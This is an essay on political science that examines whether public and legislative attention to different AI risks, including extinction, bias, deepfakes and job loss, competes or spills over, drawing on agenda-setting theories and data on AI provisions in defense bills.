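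Adler and Wilkerson quote the political scientist Arthur Bentley, who wrote in 1908 that most bills become law after a "fight for space in the calendar" rather than a more direct fight with opponents. *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points* (Adler and Wilkerson, 2013) quotes a Senate committee staffer: "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation."

Compulsory business takes up much of Congress's floor time, so optional bills compete for far less time than Congress has in total. Suppose a chamber has 100 days of floor time and compulsory business takes 80 of them. If a budget crisis takes ten more, the time left for optional bills halves from 20 days to ten, even though the crisis takes only a tenth of the chamber's total time. Most AI bills are optional, since no program runs out of money if they fail to pass.

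The U.S. government shut down in late 2018 over money for a wall on the Mexican border. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) describe how President Trump gave way but declared an emergency to pay for the wall anyway. Congress then spent time reconsidering the powers it had given to presidents and left many other problems unaddressed. A dispute like this can keep Congress from taking up an AI bill even if interest in AI has not fallen.

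Congress doesn't always complete its compulsory business. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, the political scientist Adler complains that it often neglects regular renewals and leaves programs and departments running on autopilot. So the staffer's "nine out of ten" is a poor estimate for today. But skipping a renewal makes room for an AI bill only if lawmakers use the time to legislate on something else, and they may spend it fighting over the budget instead.

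### Parallel and serial processing

Congress can handle more issues at once at some stages of a bill than at others. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe this difference with two terms from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In parallel processing, an organization works on many issues at once because separate groups handle them. In serial processing, it works on only one or a few issues at a time.

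Government handles most issues in parallel. Each subject has its own community of specialists, including committee members, their aides, officials and lobbyists, so thousands of issues can advance at once. These specialists usually make small changes out of public view. Major changes need the full Congress and the president, who consider prominent issues one at a time. An issue tends to reach them when new people become interested in it or when people begin to think about it differently. The combination of gradual specialist work and limited attention from Congress and the president contributes to long periods of little change followed by abrupt shifts in policy.

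Jones and Baumgartner write that time spent on one problem "necessarily subtracts from time available for addressing others." In their example, lawmakers who concentrate on the fairness of taxes may overlook a decline in public health services. By the time they turn to public health, the problem may need a large remedy, and trouble may be building up in the management of public lands.

If the distinction holds for AI, a surge of alarm can increase bills and hearings on several AI dangers at once, because different offices and committees produce them. It can't as easily increase the number of contested bills that pass. Hearings on extinction, jobs and children's safety could therefore all increase even if these issues later compete fiercely for final passage.

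Suppose four committees each hold five AI hearings a year and each send one contested AI bill to the floor, which has time to pass two of the four. After the surge, each committee holds ten hearings and sends two bills. Hearings have doubled from 20 to 40, and every danger has received more attention than before. But if the floor still has time for only two bills, an average bill's chance of passing has fallen from one in two to one in four.

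Older evidence is consistent with this prediction. Jones and Baumgartner compared the issues that Americans named as most important with the subjects of hearings and laws. Congress discussed what worried the public, but the laws it passed matched those concerns less closely. That gap doesn't prove that issues compete for time, because lawmakers also fail to pass bills when they disagree or when a president threatens a veto.

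As with public attention, an AI bill that takes up time on a full calendar might displace a highway bill, so limited time doesn't by itself make AI bills compete mainly with one another. But several things could make them closer rivals. Leaders might treat AI as a single subject and decide that one major AI bill per Congress is enough. The few members and aides who understand the technology might put all their effort into one bill. Or technology companies might fight every AI bill so hard that leaders are unwilling to take up another. These are all plausible, but a full calendar doesn't establish that any of them happens.

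A failed bill can also be reintroduced. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) proposes that members are more likely to bring back failed bills that attracted many cosponsors, but it also notes that getting a bill through every stage is becoming harder. A popular deepfake bill that is crowded out may be delayed by two years rather than permanently defeated, though two years is a long time for rules on AI.

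### Must-pass bills

Lawmakers can save floor time by combining many measures into one bill, and Congress has done this more over the decades. Adler and Wilkerson report in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that Congress passed about 750 laws per term in the 1940s and 1950s, totaling about 2,600 pages. In the 1990s and 2000s it passed only about 450 per term, but they totaled well over 6,000 pages. The average law grew from about three and a half pages to more than 13. Counting laws therefore exaggerates how much Congress has slowed down.

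The best bill to attach a measure to is a must-pass bill, which lawmakers consider too important to let fail. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and authorizes military spending each year and usually has support from both parties. A measure inside it doesn't need its own final vote. If leaders have already set aside a week for the defense bill, adding a section on AI may take almost no extra floor time.

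Congress has enacted most of its AI measures this way. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyzed 147 documents in the AGORA database from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. A document can be a whole law or just a section of one that deals with AI. About three-quarters of the documents (111) came from the five annual defense acts that became law in that period, and the other 36 came from 19 other laws. On average, each defense act contained about 22 AI documents, compared with about two in each of the other laws.

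The next defense act, signed in December 2025, had 37 AI sections. One created a committee on advanced AI, including systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities across most kinds of work). According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, other sections removed the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from Defense Department systems, set up a working group on small drones, and promoted AI use at diplomatic posts. Because these subjects shared one bill, lawmakers did not have to choose which of them would get floor time.

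Lawmakers still had to choose what to put in the defense bill. At the end of 2024, many people saw it as the last chance for AI bills in that Congress. But the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that the final text, which the armed services committees negotiated, left many of them out. The competition had moved from the floor to the negotiations, where a measure's chances depend partly on how well it fits a defense bill and whether it might lose the bill votes.

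The content of the AGORA documents is consistent with this. The second part of *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that most of them commission studies, support research, assess AI's effects, bring people together or call for further guidance. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. About twice as many documents address risks as address harms, but this ratio doesn't compare catastrophic risk with present AI harms, because AGORA uses "risk" for properties that make a system more or less dangerous, such as bias or poor reliability, and "harm" for the damage that results.

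A defense bill can still cover very different dangers. It can easily include a review of defenses against biological attacks that use AI, or a study of AI systems that might escape military control. A rule against discrimination in private hiring is harder to justify in a military bill and more likely to meet organized opposition. Must-pass bills therefore ease the limit on legislative time unevenly, probably helping concerns about weapons and advanced AI more than concerns about biased hiring. For both, they help more with studies than with binding rules.

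Bills on present harms can sometimes pass with little floor time. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove them. Hardly anyone in Congress voted against it, so it was the kind of bill that needs little floor time. A contested bill on jobs or extinction would need more.

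### Adding capacity

Lawmakers can expand their capacity to handle issues by hiring staff, creating committees and meeting for more days. Jones and Baumgartner found that the capacity of the US government's agenda rose and fell after the Second World War, and that growth in the economy and population did not explain the changes. Capacity fell when conservatives argued that government had become too large. Capacity is therefore partly a political choice, and a shortage of time for AI bills can be a sign that the people in charge don't want more laws.

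Legislatures can also delegate work. Cox notes that Italian parliamentary committees can pass minor laws without a vote of the full chamber, and that legislatures elsewhere let executives or agencies make rules. Congress could pass one broad AI law and leave regulators to deal with bias, deepfakes and dangerous experiments at the same time. Passing that law would still take floor time. Cox also notes that the full chamber can always cancel what it has delegated.

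Added capacity helps less if it doesn't increase floor time. More aides and subcommittees produce more bills and hearings, but the floor still takes up contested bills one at a time. In the earlier example, the average bill's chances got worse when the committees doubled their output. An extra month of sessions would help more directly, although members who want to campaign at home have a reason to resist it. None of these changes is likely to come in time for a surge of alarm that lasts a few weeks.

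Two bills can compete for time in one month and still help each other over several years, because passing one law may make the next one easier. Ryan (2018), in *Constructing Congressional Activity*, found that after Congress passes legislation, even an important bill, more lawmaking tends to follow in the same policy area. Ryan argues that majorities prefer familiar subjects because they know more about the downsides and electoral benefits of acting on them. The pattern was stronger for new majorities and when the opposing party controlled the other chamber. A law on deepfakes could therefore help a later law on catastrophic risk if lawmakers regard AI as one policy area, but it may not if they treat deepfakes as a crime issue and catastrophic risk as a defense issue.

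The states are the largest source of extra capacity. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a problem that stalls nationally can sometimes advance in the states, and vice versa. Each legislature has its own floor time, so a bill on automated hiring in Colorado takes no time from a bill on catastrophic risk in California. Chinnu Parinandi, another political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, identified 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. He found no clear evidence that states were copying one another, which is consistent with legislatures working separately.

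State legislatures also have limited time, and many meet for only part of the year. Parinandi also found that states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose. He attributes this to lawmakers' fear of being blamed for policies that might seem to threaten jobs, though economic trouble may also have taken up their time. Congress can take away the extra lawmaking capacity that states provide. In 2025 the House voted to block state regulation of AI, but Congress as a whole left the states free to continue. A national ban on state rules would leave every AI concern that needs a binding law competing for time in the House and Senate.

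## The case that attention to one AI risk raises attention to others

According to the spillover view, a warning about one AI danger brings in people who had ignored the subject, and some of them go on to read, write or worry about other AI dangers. This can happen because any number of people can join an argument about AI, even though Congress can hold only one floor vote at a time. Alarm about extinction could therefore help campaigners against bias, even if those campaigners think the alarm is foolish.

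### Bringing in the audience

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on how many people take part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes the balance of forces whatever he does. Online notes on Schattschneider's 1960 book, *The Semisovereign People*, give the example of a street fight surrounded by a crowd, where the fighter who is about to lose has a reason to say something that brings the crowd in.

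Schattschneider called bringing more people into a dispute the socialization of conflict. People who expect to win try to keep the dispute private, because they can predict the result when few people are involved. Those who expect to lose appeal to the public or the government.

Warnings about extinction could help people with other complaints about AI by making the public suspicious of AI companies. Suppose a hiring program unfairly rejects someone. She is in a private dispute with an employer and a software company, both of which have more money and know more about the program, and she will probably lose if nobody else takes an interest. If the public is already suspicious of AI companies, a reporter is more likely to return her call, and a lawmaker is more likely to ask the software company for an explanation.

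Schattschneider's argument doesn't imply that the crowd will take her side. Some people who start following AI because of extinction warnings will decide the warnings are nonsense and may then distrust anyone else who criticizes the technology.

### Kingdon's spillover

John Kingdon, another political scientist, described a different kind of spillover in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in which a first law sets a principle that makes it easier to pass laws in adjacent fields. Zahariadis (2016), quoted in *spill over*, explains that this happens when advocates transfer a winning coalition from one issue to another, so success on one opens a policy window for the next.

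One of Kingdon's examples was transport deregulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* (2012) describes how the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board, came to believe that it should be abolished. He found allies ranging from the American Conservative Union to Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, and business and consumer groups also joined. Opponents couldn't easily dismiss the reform as one side's project because its supporters were so varied.

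Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and loosened federal control of trucking and railroads in 1980. By then, advocates of deregulation had a precedent and a coalition that had already won once. Members of that coalition could support the same bill for different reasons, such as a conservative's dislike of regulators or a consumer group's desire for cheaper tickets.

Kingdon's spillover differs from a spillover of attention because it depends on a bill passing. A bill that attracts a lot of interest and then fails sets no principle. Kingdon's account therefore gives people worried about extinction a reason to welcome a successful law on some smaller AI problem, but it doesn't imply that a widely read warning about one risk will help pass bills on others.

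The principle that the first law sets also matters. The idea that competition works better than price-setting by officials applied to trucks almost as directly as to airplanes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's rule on intimate images is hard to extend to an AI system that could help someone make a weapon. A law requiring developers to test AI systems before release would be easier to extend. A principle can also work against new rules, as deregulation shows. If Congress stopped the states from regulating one use of AI, companies could cite that law when asking for protection from rules on other uses.

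### How a newsroom could pass attention on

The simplest mechanism for AI begins when a warning about extinction attracts readers and an editor assigns a reporter to cover AI full time. The reporter also needs something to write about between such warnings, and by then knows researchers, company employees and lawyers, some of whom have stories about biased software or chatbots that harm children. Readers drawn by the extinction warning end up reading about these other risks too.

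Early environmental reporting is a partial precedent, but the sequence remains conjecture for AI. Newspapers employ AI reporters, but they might have hired them because ChatGPT was popular rather than because of warnings about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar objection to the claim that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think ChatGPT more plausibly caused the investment, which then increased concern about extinction. The same objection applies to claims that extinction talk had helpful effects.

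The last step is uncertain too. A reporter with a quiet week might write about bias, but could just as easily write about a new product or a company's share price.

### What lawmakers learn

Lawmakers and their aides who attend to one issue may also attend to related ones, because learning about a subject takes work and they can reuse what they learn. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, gives the example of a lawmaker who knows enough to write a bill on air pollution and can therefore help with one on water pollution. The lawmaker may find the second bill easier to think about without noticing why.

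An aide who prepares a bill on catastrophic AI risk has to learn how companies train AI systems, what tests they run and which experts to trust. Much of this knowledge is also useful for a bill on chatbots for children, but less of it is useful for a bill on job loss, which depends more on labor economics.

DeGolia looked for such spillover in data on congressional hearings and laws, mainly on energy and the environment. The two subjects' shares of all new laws tended to rise and fall together from year to year, but the correlation was only 0.31 and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Years with a larger share of hearings on energy also tended to have a larger share of environmental laws, with a correlation of 0.49. Environmental hearings and energy laws were essentially uncorrelated, at 0.02. Public concern about either subject was not clearly related to hearings on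 the other.

Environmental laws had a much stronger negative relationship with laws on defense and international affairs, at −0.58. DeGolia measured shares, which add up to 100%, so a gain for some subjects had to be a loss for others. The energy and environment figures therefore fit a Congress in which two related subjects gain together at the expense of unrelated ones. The spillover view requires the same pattern for AI risks, and this pattern is compatible with a strict limit on legislative time.

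These are simple correlations, though, as DeGolia acknowledges. An oil shortage could lead Congress to pass both energy and environmental laws without attention to either subject raising attention to the other. Long-term trends could also produce the negative correlation for defense, if its share of laws fell in the same decades that the environment's share rose. Energy and the environment are also unusually close subjects, since burning fuel causes much of the pollution, and they have more in common than deepfakes and rogue superintelligence do.

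DeGolia also expected more clustering among subjects handled by committees with broad responsibilities, and found tentative support for this. Defense and agriculture, which have relatively specialized House committees, both seemed separate from the other subjects. If the same is true of AI, attention may spill over more easily in a commerce committee that deals with chatbots, privacy and safety testing than in a labor committee that deals only with AI's effects on work.

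No comparable evidence shows that aides who learn about one AI danger later do more about others. The field experiment with state legislative offices did not track what the offices did with the knowledge, and Ryan's finding about follow-up laws supports the idea only if lawmakers regard AI as one policy area.

### Shared opponents and shared remedies

Groups with different worries can also help one another by asking for the same rules, and this mechanism is better documented. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compare two camps they call Ethics and Alignment. The stereotype is that Ethics cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, while Alignment cares about extinction. The researchers argue that this stereotype hides considerable agreement. Both camps generally think that technology companies don't take responsibility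 seriously enough, and they support many of the same policy proposals.

Bristow and colleagues also list open letters as examples of broad collaboration. One called for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, another for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and a third for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The letters show that cooperation is possible, but not that one camp's popularity increased attention to the other's concerns.

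Disclosure is perhaps the easiest remedy to share. If the law required companies to report serious incidents, the same reporting system could cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself and an AI agent that disabled its own monitoring. Testing is harder to share. Outside researchers need access to a system whatever they are looking for, so both camps gain from a right of access. But a test for racial bias won't reveal whether a system can help design a virus, so each camp still has to get its own tests into the rules.

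Liability is another shared remedy, because a rule that makes developers pay for the damage they cause can apply to defamation, discrimination or a laboratory accident. It can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so people worried about extinction can support it only because the threat of lawsuits over smaller harms might make companies more careful in general.

Research on protest movements suggests how a shared remedy could turn into a shared agenda. *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* (Ring-Ramirez and Earl, 2021) studies "agenda spillover," in which one movement seriously and lastingly adopts another's goals, as when an environmental group makes racial justice part of its program. Earlier studies had usually picked movements that already seemed connected, so Ring-Ramirez and Earl examined every possible pair of movements in a large database of protests. They found that the chance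 of spillover depended on the characteristics of the movements and of the protest sector as a whole, and to a lesser extent on the political context.

They expected people who belong to two movements to carry goals between them, and leaders to attach themselves to causes that are becoming popular. Neither is certain to happen with AI. Bristow and colleagues note that Ethics and Alignment grew out of different academic disciplines and that their communities have often had little real contact.

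The benefits may also be uneven. Ring-Ramirez and Earl cite a 2014 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that lower-status movements take up the concerns of higher-status ones at individual protests. In AI politics, a small group that fears extinction has more reason to talk about jobs than a large labor union has to talk about extinction.

### One issue with several aspects, or several issues

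All of these mechanisms work better if people think of AI as one issue. If a reader worries that a few companies are releasing technology they don't fully control, stories about extinction and deepfakes both confirm that worry. Another reader might regard deepfakes as a crime problem, job loss as an economic problem and extinction as science fiction. An alarming story about one gives that reader little reason to think about the others.

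Spillover depends on whether people connect the issues, as reporters apparently helped them do with the Gulf War and the recession in Zhu's data. Experts may see connections that most people don't. DeGolia adds that people are more likely to confuse a new issue with others when they know little about it. This may have helped attention spread from one AI risk to another while AI was unfamiliar. That spillover could weaken as people learn to tell the risks apart.

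Institutions can also differ in whether they treat AI as one issue or several. A newspaper with an AI desk treats it as one, and so does a pollster who records every answer that mentions AI under one heading. Congress, with its many committees, mostly treats it as several. A warning could therefore raise readers' interest in many AI dangers without affecting most of the committees that would have to act on them.

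Even if everyone agreed that AI was one issue, its dangers could still compete for attention as attributes of that issue. Research on which attributes gain prominence is called second-level agenda-setting. In election coverage, for example, a candidate is the subject, and honesty and competence are attributes that reporters can emphasize or neglect. A candidate can become much better known while the public hears less about one of these attributes.

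The same can happen to present AI harms. In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI in one month, of which 30 are about present harms, 10 about extinction and 60 about products and business. After a dramatic warning, it publishes 200, with 40 on present harms, 80 on extinction and 80 on products and business. Stories on present harms increase by a third, but their share of AI coverage drops from 30% to 20%.

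These figures could reasonably please or worry a campaigner against bias. More people may read about bias than before. But if asked what the problem with AI is, more of those readers will probably mention extinction first. If a politician then promises to "do something about AI", the promise may have nothing to do with bias.

### Who argues that AI worries are complements

Most people who make the case for spillover are answering the charge that talk of extinction distracts from other AI risks. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald, who accepted that attention is limited but pointed out that the distraction argument overlooks how extinction risk could draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or how attention to one danger of a technology could lead people to notice its other dangers. Grunewald also gathered data on searches, social media followers and funding, and considered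 none of it conclusive by itself.

Swoboda and colleagues offer a reason to expect that attention to extinction risk will raise attention to other AI risks. Anyone who takes extinction seriously has to consider many routes to it, and some of those routes begin with problems that already exist. They also doubt that technology companies would gain from using extinction as a distraction, because frightened voters and politicians would probably demand more regulation of today's AI as well.

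Some people who fear extinction from AI go further and describe worries about AI as complements, meaning that more of one tends to increase the others. They argue that learning a new reason to fear a technology doesn't usually make someone less afraid of its other effects. They also argue that most measures against one AI danger either help with the others or don't affect them. They allow for exceptions, such as a fixed budget or a quick fix that works on today's systems but would fail on more powerful ones.

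The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term AI risks together, partly because decisions made now can limit later choices. Price agrees with people who worry about distraction that time and money are limited, but he thinks this is a reason to combine the work, because dividing it among separate groups of specialists is inefficient.

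These arguments mix two kinds of complement. Two policies are complements if each makes the other work better, and two worries are complements if people who have one are more likely to develop the other. Price makes a good case for the first kind, but a claim about what sensible regulators should do is weak evidence of how editors and voters behave. Even if the best law would cover both bias and extinction, reporters could still ignore bias during a month of extinction stories.

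Many of the people making these arguments, including Swoboda's coauthor Uuk, also have some connection to work on extreme risks. Price used to direct a Cambridge research center on existential risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist best known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, is an exception. He once accepted the distraction argument but now says he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one about complementary worries, because it doesn't depend on the camps liking each other or sharing a view of AI.

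### When one danger defines the problem

The spillover view is harder to defend when a danger is so dramatic that it changes what people think AI policy is for. Schattschneider's idea of widening conflicts supports the view, but he also wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Whoever decides what a conflict is about also influences which solutions people consider.

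If the problem with AI is that a superintelligent system could escape human control, the obvious remedies are limits on training the most powerful systems and tests for dangerous abilities. Neither would cover a small program that screens job applicants. Swoboda and colleagues concede a version of this point, noting that people who worry about present harms might want companies to remove biased and toxic material from training data, but that on some theories of extinction risk this would not help.

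The argument also applies in reverse. If the problem with AI is discrimination, the obvious remedies are audits and stronger civil rights enforcement. A company could pass every audit and obey civil rights law and still build a system that nobody can control.

California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk shows how legislation aimed at one danger can leave out others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it focused on the largest AI models and, in his view, overlooked the risks of smaller, specialized ones. He also said it might burden the state's AI companies, so it is hard to know how much the objection about smaller models mattered. Newsom did sign bills on deepfakes, so the narrow scope of this bill did not prevent the state from acting on at least one other harm.

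Schattschneider wrote that "every great conflict overwhelms a multitude of lesser ones," although some people cite him in support of spillover. He thought the greatest hazard to a cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that drew away the public's attention and loyalty. On this account, a smaller AI concern gains from a larger one only if its supporters can connect the two. They might argue, for example, that a company that can't stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice to children shouldn't be trusted to build far more powerful AI. Supporters of a copyright bill would find such a connection harder to make.

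The problem can also arise among people who fear catastrophe. Someone who fears terrorists using AI may want a few well-guarded organizations to control it, while someone who fears tyranny wants to prevent that. More attention to one of these fears could therefore make it harder to act on the other.

### When the camps attack each other

Spillover also depends on what campaigners do with the attention they get. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause gained more than 30,000 signatures and much media coverage. But according to Bristow and colleagues, it also drew strong criticism from researchers who were trying to reduce AI's harm to society and thought the letter disregarded existing dangers.

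Bristow and colleagues describe how hostile the argument became. People in the Ethics camp called fears of extinction a fixation or compared them to religion. People in the Alignment camp dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues", and some gloated when their own cause received more coverage. Such attacks take effort away from persuading legislators, and a legislator who hears each camp call the other's concerns imaginary has an excuse to ignore both.

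Public quarrels can attract attention, so the fight over the letter may have introduced some people to both sets of concerns. But Bristow and colleagues worry that people will take opposing sides and that political parties will then adopt the division, which could lead to deadlock over regulation. Price calls the polarization an unnecessary distraction from important issues.

Schattschneider quotes the sociologist E. A. Ross, who thought that every social conflict interferes with every other unless their dividing lines coincide, in which case they strengthen each other. If the same people oppose the same companies over bias, jobs and extinction, each dispute adds to the others. The dividing lines in AI politics only partly coincide. An employers' association may fight rules on automated hiring but have no opinion about superintelligence, while an AI company may support safety tests but resist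 paying for copyrighted training data.

When the public links AI concerns, hostility toward one can spread to the others, just as support can. Some people who fear extinction complain that Republicans came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and misinformation, which many Republicans regarded as left-wing censorship. They say officials in the Trump administration distrusted anyone who used the word and would discuss extinction only after someone explained that it was a separate subject. If they are right, treating AI as one issue made officials less willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

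## The case that timing decides which AI concerns gain

Interest in AI comes in bursts. A new system or a warning fills the news for a few weeks, and then most people turn to other things. On the timing view, a burst draws attention to AI as a whole, so extinction, deepfakes and job loss can all gain an audience at once. These concerns start to compete when lawmakers decide to act, because lawmakers can adopt only a few measures before interest fades. Supporters of a concern win if they have a workable proposal in front of the right institution at that moment. Otherwise, they can lose even if people care as much as before.

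The timing view incorporates much of the spillover account of audiences and much of the displacement account of legislatures, but it differs from both on why one AI concern does better than another. If it is right, campaigners against bias who failed to get a law in 2023 should ask whether they had a bill ready instead of blaming the people who talked about extinction that year.

### Problems, proposals and politics

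Kingdon's idea that one law can make the next easier to pass is part of a larger theory of when governments act. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that he rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, then experts work out the options, then leaders pick the best one. He thought these activities, which he called streams, go on separately and in any order.

In the problem stream, people persuade officials that some condition is a problem the government should deal with. They point to statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programs. Attention moves quickly from one problem to another.

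In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional aides and lobbyists work on proposals. They suggest an idea, hear objections and revise it, often for years, a process Kingdon called softening up. A proposal usually survives only if specialists think it would work and share the values behind it. It must also be affordable and have some chance of pleasing the public and elected officials.

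The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organized groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A policy window opens when the streams come together, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is available, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Someone usually has to join the streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They prepare proposals beforehand and then look for a problem to attach them to, because attention moves faster than anyone can draft a good law. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand."

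The concern that opens a policy window therefore need not determine which policy is adopted. Someone who has wanted stricter liability for software companies since the 1990s could offer it as the answer to deepfakes one year and to uncontrollable AI agents the next. People worried about extinction might produce a burst of attention to AI and then see a copyright bill pass because it was ready before theirs.

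Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep attending to a problem only when they know a solution exists. An AI danger with no agreed remedy could therefore lose their attention even if no other issue gained it.

Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's reasons. People may think the government has fixed the problem, or they may give up hope that it will. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Supporters of action may also never agree on a single proposal. That is a real danger for people who fear extinction from AI, because some want a ban on superintelligence while others want licenses, tests or a treaty.

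Action on one AI concern could harm the others most directly by leading people to believe that the problem of AI is fixed. If Congress passes a popular law on deepfakes, its members can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and the policy window closes for other AI concerns. Kingdon's spillover would have the opposite effect, with the first law making others easier to pass. The outcome probably depends on whether the first law satisfies the demand for action or mainly persuades people that action is possible.

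Later scholars separated the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from the window for getting a policy adopted. Signé describes a 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and someone must then find a majority for it in a "decision window". In a 2024 revision by Øvald, the first window produces only a commitment to do something. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that political leaders build the majority through concessions and package deals. Such a package can cover two AI dangers at once, as the annual defense bill can.

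### Focusing events and fading interest

Policy windows often seem to open after disasters. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. According to Signé, he found that they don't automatically open a window. An event is more likely to open one if the public already takes an interest in the subject, the causes and harm are clear, and organized groups are ready to use it.

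Some AI dangers fit this definition much better than others. A hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants over several years does a lot of damage, but not on any particular day or in any particular place. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot has a date, and the parents can describe it to a committee. The extinction warnings of September 2026 drew a huge audience, but a resignation harms nobody, so they were not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, that would be a focusing event. People who fear extinction would cite it, and so would anyone promoting a cybersecurity bill.

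In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest usually develops, using the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. At first the public ignores the problem. Then people discover it with alarm and feel euphorically confident that society can solve it. Next they realize what significant progress would cost. Interest then gradually declines. Finally the issue enters a "post-problem" stage, in which Downs thought it would almost always get more attention than it had before its discovery.

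The stage at which people consider what they would have to give up to solve a problem should affect some AI concerns more than others. Most voters would give up nothing under a law against sexual deepfakes, but a halt to the most powerful systems would mean giving up profits, possible medicines and perhaps a lead over China. Supporters of a halt therefore have more reason to act quickly, while the public is still alarmed.

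Downs relied on his impressions, so Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle using 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Organizational activity was highest during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, such as defense and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

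A burst can therefore leave behind agencies whose staff keep working after the public loses interest. If a government sets up an AI office during an extinction scare, it may still be there five years later to study job loss. But the federal government was growing anyway, and the rise wasn't universal. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, and Peters and Hogwood's table shows 16 changes there in the 1930s and an average of about 16 per decade after the peak.

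### Long calm and sudden change

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining how a proposal gets its chance than why most policies stay the same for decades. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed both in 1993 with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic give the example of German citizenship law in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*. A 1913 law stayed in force through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and postwar West Germany, with only small changes to the rules. In 1999 parliament replaced it with a law that let children born and raised in Germany become citizens whatever their parents' descent.

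During the calm periods, a single interest may dominate the specialists who handle a subject. Baumgartner and Jones called this a policy monopoly. Such a monopoly depends on a favorable public image of the policy, which gives outsiders little reason to interfere. Baumgartner and colleagues cite civilian nuclear power, which specialists ran largely undisturbed while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical skill. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents got people to think about danger and environmental damage instead.

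A changed image attracts new participants, who bring the issue to new venues, meaning other institutions with authority to act on it. Campaigners who fail in one venue can try another, a tactic called venue shopping. Attention can then reinforce itself, because each newcomer gives others a reason to join. Baumgartner and colleagues call this positive feedback, and their example is American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers cannot say which of the three was the initial cause, and after 1968 the three no longer moved together.

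AI has also had a favorable image, as a source of growth and a contest with China. Stories about chatbots hurting children and stories about systems escaping control both damage that image. While a policy monopoly is collapsing, the people who tell these stories help each other, even if they dislike one another. They start to compete when somebody has to write the new rules and decide what a new agency will do. Those decisions can last long after the public loses interest, so a concern left out may not get another chance for years.

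AI concerns don't all need the same window when they can be pursued in different venues. Artists can sue over training data, parents can complain to state attorneys general, and people who fear a loss of control can approach national security officials. The risk is that opponents can change venues too. Baumgartner and colleagues describe research by Virginie Guiraudon on European immigration policy, in which campaigners for immigrants' rights won cases in national courts and their opponents then went to the European Union and weakened those victories. AI companies that dislike state laws have similarly asked Congress to override them.

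### How friction turns steady pressure into jumps

In punctuated equilibrium theory, dramatic change can happen without a dramatic cause. Legislatures have friction, meaning everything that makes action difficult, from the effort of noticing a problem to the need for a majority in two chambers. Pressure builds until it is strong enough to overcome that friction.

Researchers look for the resulting pattern with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the rare values in a set of numbers are. They take each value's distance from the average, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Policy that mostly stays the same but occasionally changes sharply has a higher kurtosis.

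Suppose pressure for a policy grows by one unit a month, and policy changes only when six units have built up, then moves by all six. Policy stays the same for five months and changes by 6 in the sixth. The average monthly change is 1, so five months are 1 below the average and one month is 5 above it. The variance is (5 × 1 + 25) ÷ 6, or 5. The average fourth power of these deviations is (5 × 1 + 625) ÷ 6, or 105. Kurtosis is 105 ÷ 5², or 4.2.

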